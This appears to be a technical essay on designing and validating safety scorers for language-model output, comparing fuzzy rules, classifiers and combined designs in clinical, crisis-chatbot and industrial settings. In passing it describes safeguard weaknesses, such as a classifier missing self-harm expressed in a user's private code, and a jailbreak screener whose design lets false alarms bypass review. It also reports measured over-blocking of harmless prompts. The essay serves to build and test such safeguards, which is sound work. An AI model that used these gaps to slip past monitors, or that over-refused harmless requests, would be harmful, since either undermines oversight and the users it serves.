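Here *n* is the number of drafts, *p* is the number of weights besides the constant, and *R*² measures how much of the outcome the model explains. *S* is usually 0.9, meaning the fitted weights should need to shrink by only about 10% to suit new cases. When one draft in a thousand is harmful, this version of *R*² cannot exceed 0.0157. If the model reaches 15% of that maximum, a common cautious assumption, fitting three weights requires about 11,500 drafts, of which 11 or 12 would be harmful. Fitting seven weights, roughly the number ANFIS would fit for the clinic, requires about 26,700 drafts, of which 27 would be harmful.

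These figures are lower than the rule of thumb, but they cover only overfitting. A clinic that compares the score with a threshold of 0.002 also needs an accurate base rate. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, harmful drafts. Finding that many would mean labelling about 96,000 random drafts, which would take 4,800 hours.

Labelling only the drafts that an existing scorer stops takes far less time. In the earlier example, reading all 2,093 stopped drafts took 105 hours and turned up 95 harmful ones. The clinic would also have to label a random sample of released drafts and give each one more weight in the fitting, to make up for the many that nobody read. Even then, a sample of 3,000 released drafts would probably contain none of the five harmful ones that were released. A model fitted this way would learn mostly about the kinds of harm that the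 existing scorer already catches.

Doctors can write the four rules without any examples of harmful drafts, but they need such examples to test the rules. If the rules missed 5 of 100 harmful drafts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

A team short of examples might insert errors into sound drafts, but some inserted errors do no harm. Hassan and Kaabouch (2026) met this problem in *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution*, where they trained an ANFIS to tell whether a quantum computer's wrong result came from a software bug or from hardware noise. In 40% of cases, the inserted bug did not change the program's measurable results. They removed those examples, which would have taught the system to report bugs in normal output. They also added a veto that reports a bug whenever the result is much further from the expected one than noise normally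 explains. The combined system was right for 89.5% of 105 test programs, and for 93.3% of 30 longer ones on a second machine with every threshold fixed in advance. A clinic that made harmful drafts this way would need doctors to confirm that each inserted error could hurt a patient.

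## When to use fuzzy rules, a classifier or both

The usual argument for writing a scorer's rules by hand is that harmful examples are scarce. Scarcity is a good reason not to fit a large model, but it doesn't show that the hand-written rules should be fuzzy.

### Conditions said to favour fuzzy rules

When there are few labelled harms, hand-written rules have the advantage of needing labelled drafts only for testing, but equal-weight sums of the signals and models that read a written policy share that advantage.

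Having **few, well-measured signals** favours small models of any kind, because a logistic regression on only two signals is as easy to check as a rule base. Signals taken from text are often measured badly. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a system that looks for words in a model's answer that the sources do not support. Its word-level detector has an F1 of 59%, misses nearly half of the unsupported words, and is wrong in a third of its flags. If the clinic's checking program missed half of the unsupported claims, a draft with *h* = 5 and four unsupported claims in ten would score 0.49 instead of 0.68, and would go to a second check instead of a clinician.

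**Graded severity on which experts agree**

Agreement varies between studies. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology rated 94 messages to mental-health chatbots. They chose the same severity level for 59 and were within one level for 89. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of chatbot advice on bone injuries, reviewers agreed less about harm than about anything else they rated. But raters agreed closely on safety in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, which covered 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease.

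The clinic needs doctors' severity ratings to agree more closely than within one level. If five levels were spread evenly over the scale for *h*, neighbouring levels would be 2.5 points apart. A draft with three of ten claims unsupported scores 0.31 at *h* = 2.5 and 0.59 at *h* = 5, so the pipeline would release it under one doctor's rating and recheck it under the other's.

When a policy changes often, an engineer can edit a rule in minutes, but a new policy may also require new signals. Lyu and colleagues turned clinicians' decisions into four all-or-nothing checks on a chatbot's replies. A language model answers 15 questions about each conversation, a text search for the American crisis numbers answers a 16th, and the checks compute a verdict from the 16 answers. When the clinicians revised the rules, the team also reworded the questions. After both changes, the share of blocked replies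 rose from 6% to 16% on 500 prompts that sound risky but that most of a panel of guard models had judged harmless.

Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 of the 80 replies that the full revision blocked. The rewording therefore caused most of the increase, and a team that tested only its rule change would have missed it.

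Rules have an advantage when each decision must be justified, because anyone can recompute a verdict and name the rule behind it. For example, Lyu and colleagues traced most of the extra blocking to 56 conversations in which the language model had left one fact undetermined. However, a record of the rules applied doesn't show whether the facts were true.

Some justifications require only that a system give the same answer when rerun. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, argues that regulators and opposing experts must be able to reproduce every score, and so uses a small text classifier with frozen weights. The clinic needs rules only if it must also show that it applied reasons it had chosen in advance.

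### Conditions said to favour classifiers

When harm is visible only in the text, as in the asthma reply, some part of the pipeline has to read the text to catch it. But a single message may not contain enough information. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a commercial mental-health chatbot. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for urges to self-harm, and the safety classifier did not respond when later messages contained only the code.

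When risk depends on many interacting cues, a classifier can learn combinations that would require hundreds of rules, provided those combinations occur often enough in the labelled data. Even then, a single model may not be the best design. One model trained for HaluGate to both find unsupported words and identify what was wrong with them had an F1 of only 21.7%. HaluGate now uses one model to find the words and another to compare them with the source.

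A large labelled dataset can still contain few harmful examples. In Atri's contract data, only about 0.6% of the examples were positive. The best classifier found 98% of them and had a ROC-AUC of about 0.985, but its F1 was 0.30, which implies that only about 18% of the examples it flagged were positive.

The longer a policy stays the same, the more use a team gets from the labels made under it. But drift can still cause a classifier to fail.

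### Classifier scores as inputs to the rules

The clinic could keep its four rules and add a classifier that reads the draft:

1. The classifier outputs *d*, a score for how likely the draft's conclusion is to be unsafe.
2. A membership function for "high danger score" rises from 0 at *d* = 0.2 to 1 at *d* = 0.6.
3. The degree of "signs of error" is the larger of the degrees of "high danger score" and "high unsupported share".
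4. The four rules use "signs of error" in place of "high unsupported share".

The classifier supplies evidence of an error, and the rules account for how severe the error would be. For example, the asthma reply with *h* = 10 and *u* = 0 scored 0.5 under the original rules. If *d* is 0.4, "signs of error" holds to degree 0.5, the score rises to 0.70, and the draft goes to a clinician. A parking message with *h* = 1 and the same *d* scores 0.25, so the pipeline releases it.

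The curve for *d* depends on the classifier's scale. If a new version gave the asthma reply 0.2 instead of 0.4, the draft would go back to a second check. The clinic would have to redraw the curve or recalibrate the classifier after each update.

HaluGate also applies hand-set severity levels to learned outputs. A flagged passage gets a severity of 4 if the source contradicts it and 2 if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source supports the passage, the system drops the flag. The second model can thus remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the detector missed. An operator decides whether to warn the user, block the answer or only log the problem. The clinic could adopt the distinction between contradicted and unmentioned claims, since *u* counts them equally.

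### Sentra-Guard's weighted sum

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, combine learned scores without fuzzy rules. Their system screens prompts for attempts to get around a language model's safety training. It translates each prompt into English and computes three scores:

- *P*, a fine-tuned text classifier's probability that the prompt is harmful
- *R*, a score based on the prompt's similarity to stored harmful and safe examples
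- *Z*, a general language model's estimate of how well the label "harmful" fits, made without training on such prompts

The risk score is *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*R* + *w*₃*Z*. The weights are set in advance, but the paper does not give their values. With equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 produce 0.4, and so do three scores of 0.4. The sum doesn't show that the first three scores disagree, so the system checks for disagreement separately and sends those prompts, along with borderline ones, to a person.

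In the published pseudocode, however, the system blocks every prompt at or above the threshold before it checks for disagreement, so only prompts below the threshold can reach a reviewer. Review therefore helps prevent misses but not false alarms. For example, the system blocked harmless prompts about a "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument. A clinic should place its review band on both sides of the threshold.

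Hasan and colleagues report that the system missed 1 of 24,145 harmful prompts, but their account of the data raises doubts. The test set was supposed to be 15% of a dataset called HarmBench-28K, or about 4,200 prompts if the name reflects its size. They also write in one place that the classifier was trained partly on a second collection, and in another that this collection was reserved for testing. If some test prompts were also used in training, a near-perfect result would not be surprising. They warn that the threshold, tuned on one dataset, may not suit other kinds of attack.

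Once a reviewer confirms that a prompt is harmful, the system can store it as a new example in under two minutes, whereas retraining the classifier takes two to four hours. Learned systems can therefore also adapt quickly, but a stored example helps only with similar prompts.

Having people review the cases where scorers disagree is a sensible use of their time, but this approach has had little testing. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes it for language models that rate compliance with regulations, but leaves validation to future work. The four small models in that study matched the annotated answers only 52% to 69% of the time. Models can also agree and be wrong, so a clinic that reviewed only disagreements would miss the errors that all its scorers share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) concludes that agreement alone does not make a decision reliable.

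### Rules for the cases a classifier is unsure of

In another design, the classifier decides the clear cases and fuzzy rules route the rest. For example, the pipeline could release drafts with *d* below 0.05, send those above 0.6 to a clinician, and apply the four rules to those in between.

Atri's system sends cases that score in the middle band, between its two thresholds, straight to people and decides the rest automatically. It sets the thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible while keeping the error rate among those decisions at 2% or less. The system includes a fuzzy layer, but only the original score determines whether a case goes to a person.

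An error limit of this kind offers little protection when positives are rare. If 0.6% of drafts are positive, a system that labelled every draft negative would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. It would meet the 2% limit and miss every positive. The clinic should set a separate limit on the share of harmful drafts that the system misses.

Drafts that the classifier confidently misjudges also bypass the rules. If *d* is calibrated, a draft with *d* = 0.03 has a 3% chance of being harmful, 15 times the clinic's cost-based review threshold of 0.2%. For serious topics, the lower limit would have to be near 0.002, and few classifiers are accurate enough at such low probabilities. Since the fuzzy arithmetic takes very little compute, the clinic may as well apply the rules to every draft unless measuring *u* takes a lot.

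### Veto rules first

If vetoes come before the scorer, the pipeline sends anything that matches a veto to a clinician and scores only the rest. The intensive-care tasks for which Devanand and colleagues would not routinely use language models, such as drug dosing and triage, are a good starting point for the veto list.

The clinic also has to decide what the program should do when it cannot determine whether a veto applies. Lyu and colleagues assumed the more cautious answer whenever a fact was undetermined. On the 500 test prompts, their system left 56 replies unchanged, added a referral to 364 and blocked 80. If it had treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24. If it had sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, that person would have had to read 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious setting, but Lyu and colleagues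 do not consider the system ready for use.

### Fitted curves under fixed rules

A clinic with some labelled drafts can keep the wording and conclusions of its rules and fit only the curves. The doctors first set a range for each end point. They might allow "high consequence" to begin between *h* = 1 and 3 and reach degree 1 between *h* = 5 and 8. An algorithm then searches those ranges for the end points with the lowest cost of misses and reviews, and the doctors approve the result.

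The ranges keep "high" close to what the doctors mean by it, and using the product for "and" keeps the score monotonic. Fitting four end points also takes fewer labels than training a full ANFIS. But if the doctors' conclusions are badly wrong, no choice of curves within the ranges will correct them.

### Giving a fuzzy score an error rate

Labelled drafts can show how often drafts with a given fuzzy score are harmful. Suppose doctors label 2,500 random drafts and find 19 harmful ones, a higher rate than in the earlier examples.

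| Fuzzy score | Drafts | Harmful | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 600 | 3 | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.65 or more | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from isotonic regression, which keeps the rates as close as possible to the observed ones while never letting them fall as the score rises. The observed rate drops between the second and third bands, so the method gives both bands the same rate of 4 harmful drafts in 1,000. It can also work on individual scores without bands. If review is worthwhile above a 0.2% chance of harm, the clinic should review every draft that scores 0.25 or more.

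Isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means less risk on average, and that future drafts will resemble the labelled ones. Its estimates are not guaranteed. Finding one harmful draft in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.56%, so even the lowest band might deserve review.

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. One of them, conformal risk control, starts with a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. *CARE* (2026) applies it to medical summaries. For the clinic, the loss could be 1 when the pipeline releases a harmful draft and 0 otherwise. If *k* of the *n* labelled drafts are harmful and fall below the release threshold, the clinic chooses the highest threshold for which

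(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the highest acceptable rate. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next draft is harmful and released. With *α* at 0.2% and *n* at 2,500, *k* can be at most 4. Of the thresholds in the table, the clinic would choose 0.35, which releases 1,600 drafts, four of them harmful.

This guarantees an average of at most 0.2% over repeated samples of labelled and future drafts. A clinic with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about an example with 300 labelled answers and a target of 6.5%. Its expected error rate is at most 19/301, or 6.3%, but the rate in any one test can exceed the target.

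*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes Learn-then-Test, which offers a stronger guarantee. It accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the target. The clinic can test its thresholds from strictest to loosest. At 0.25, one harmful draft out of 2,500 is released, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.19%, so the threshold passes. At 0.35, four harmful drafts are released and the limit is 0.37%, so the threshold fails. The clinic would therefore use 0.25 and review 600 more of the 2,500 drafts.

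Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and future drafts together would not change any statistical pattern. A new language model can break this assumption, as can using the same drafts to tune the curves and calibrate the threshold. The guarantee applies to drafts overall, so some types of message can have a much higher error rate. If 2% of messages concerned blood thinners and only those messages received harmful replies, an overall rate of 0.2% would mean that 10% of them did.

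The pipeline can also miss a large share of harmful drafts even when those misses are a small share of all drafts. At a threshold of 0.35, it misses 4 of the 19 harmful drafts, or 21%. To limit this miss rate, the clinic can apply the formula to harmful drafts alone. With 19 harmful drafts, a 5% target requires a threshold that stops all of them. A 1% target requires at least 99 harmful drafts.

Harmful drafts can also reach patients by passing the second check. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) examines how separate checks on each stage can control the risk of a whole pipeline. The clinic's simplest option is to count the harmful drafts released at either stage and calibrate on that total.

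### What 300 clean test cases prove

If a scorer stops all *N* harmful cases in a test, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at confidence 1 − *δ* is

1 − *δ*^(1/*N*),

a formula that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to plan tests of automated controllers. With 300 cases and 95% confidence, it gives 0.99%. A scorer with no misses in 300 independent harmful cases could therefore still miss about 1 in 100. A single miss would raise the limit to 1.6%. The quick approximation is 3/*N*, known as the rule of three.

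The cases must be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 drafts do not count as 300 cases, because a scorer that fails on one version will probably fail on others. The cases must also be harmful. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read 600 random conversations and found none in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources, which limits such failures to about 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. The language model that screened conversations for the audit flagged all six, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

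If one draft in a thousand is harmful, a team sampling at random would have to read about 300,000 drafts to find 300 harmful ones, which would take about 15,000 hours. Most teams will have to collect harmful cases from incident reports or write their own, and the 1% limit then applies only to cases like those.

### Comparing the candidates at equal reviewer load

A team can choose between scorers as follows:

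1. Define harm and set a price for each kind of miss and for each review.
2. Run all the candidates on the same incoming drafts without acting on their scores, while the existing process decides what to send.
3. Set each candidate's threshold so that all of them stop the same number of drafts, no more than the reviewers can read.
4. Label the drafts that one candidate stops and another releases.
5. Add up the costs, choose a candidate, and confirm the result on new drafts.

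The penalties for errors should cover omissions as well as bad advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible medical actions, counting both the harm of omitting an appropriate action and the harm of taking an inappropriate one.

Equal load makes the comparison fair, since a scorer that stops more drafts will usually catch more harm. It also reduces the labelling. Suppose two scorers each stop 2,000 of 100,000 drafts and 1,400 of these are the same. The scorers differ only in the 600 drafts that each stops alone, so doctors need to read 1,200 drafts, which takes 60 hours at three minutes each. If they find 18 harmful drafts in one group and 9 in the other, the first scorer looks better, but two equally good scorers would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. The doctors won't see harmful drafts that both scorers release, so the team still needs a separate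 set of test cases.

The ranking can reverse depending on how misses are weighted against reviews. Suppose 100 of the drafts are harmful, ten of them severely. Suppose also that missing a severely harmful draft is as bad as having to do 5,000 reviews, and missing any other harmful draft is as bad as having to do 200.

| Scorer | Reviews | Ordinary harms missed | Severe harms missed | Total cost, in reviews |
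|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 2,000 | 29 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 12,800 |
| Classifier | 2,000 | 16 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 25,200 |

The classifier misses fewer harmful drafts but costs nearly twice as much. It would be better only if a severe miss cost less than about 870 reviews. The team can ask its doctors whether a severe miss costs more or less than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The comparison includes only ten severe cases, so the team should also collect more before trusting the difference.

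The downside of stopping a draft depends on what review can achieve. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on an error's likelihood, its impact and whether a person can correct it. For example, a clinician who sees only the out-of-date record that the model used may approve its wrong advice.

### Messages in the clinic

The clinic should begin by having a clinician read every draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also supports use only when a clinician reviews each draft.

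Clinicians who review every draft can produce labels with little extra work by recording whether the original draft could have caused harm. An edit alone is a poor label, since many edits only shorten a reply or change its tone. The task affects how quickly harmful examples accumulate. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, reviewers rated 2% to 3% of model-written ward records for poisoned patients as highly harmful, compared with 0.8% of physicians' records. At a rate of 2%, 5,000 drafts would yield about 100 harmful examples, compared with five at a rate of 0.1%.

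During this period the four rules can order the clinicians' queue, with vetoes for stopping medicines and for possible emergencies. The clinic can then fit a regression to the same signals, train a text classifier, and compare both with the rules. The best design will probably use the classifier's score as an input to a small readable model, because both the text and the severity of an error matter. The clinic should use the comparison to choose between fuzzy rules and a regression for that small model. It could then release the lowest-consequence messages without review and keep reading the rest.

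### A chatbot that may meet users in crisis

A chatbot has to reply within seconds, so a clinician usually can't read the reply first. The signs of danger are mostly in the user's words, which favours a learned detector that reads the whole conversation. Fuzzy rules would add little unless the chatbot also had reliable graded signals, such as a validated distress score.

Exact rules are better for checking whether a reply contains required content. Lyu and colleagues compared their rules with a language model that judged the replies directly. Of 65 replies that included a crisis number, the model flagged 55 for lacking a crisis resource. When the team asked the same model only whether those 55 replies included one, it answered yes for 54. A text search makes this check without error as long as its list of numbers suits the user's country.

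The judge raised false alarms for 28% of the messages that needed no crisis resource, compared with 48% for the rules, and each method missed 2 of 13 real crises. The rules relied on a language model for almost all their facts, so they could not correct its mistakes about the user.

When a pipeline has several safety layers, one can catch risks that another misses. In the 20,000 conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicide or self-harm risk that the safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself provided crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

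The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Adding a crisis number to a normal reply does little harm, so the threshold can be low. Replacing the reply with a standard message could leave a distressed person feeling dismissed, so it needs a higher threshold. The team should count both missed risks and false alarms, as in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), where clinicians rated whether each response escalated too little or too much.

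### Maintenance advice in a plant

Suppose a language model advises technicians on repairing pumps and valves. Conditions favour hand-written rules if the plant has sensor readings, a hazard class for each machine and approved manuals, but few recorded accidents, and if it has to document its safety decisions.

Using fuzzy rules, a classifier or both does not justify letting the pipeline make the safety decision. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with eight other agencies, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. As quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, it says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* lists human involvement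 in critical decisions and manual overrides among its recommendations.

The plant should therefore send an engineer any advice to bypass a safety device, work on live equipment or exceed an approved limit. If it handles 2,000 requests a month and 5% concern hazardous machines, an engineer can read all 100 replies in five hours at three minutes each. A simple rule based on hazard class is enough for these requests, so the fuzzy score only has to sort the low-hazard ones.

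A text classifier could help recognise unusual wordings of forbidden advice, and the plant could test it on sound instructions into which engineers had inserted errors. But no test of realistic size would show that the pipeline is safe enough to replace a physical safeguard. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites the classical result that it takes very many trials to show that a failure probability is very small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous replies get through, the plant would need about 30,000 independent dangerous cases without a miss. Pressure-relief valves and lockouts should therefore work whatever the language model writes.
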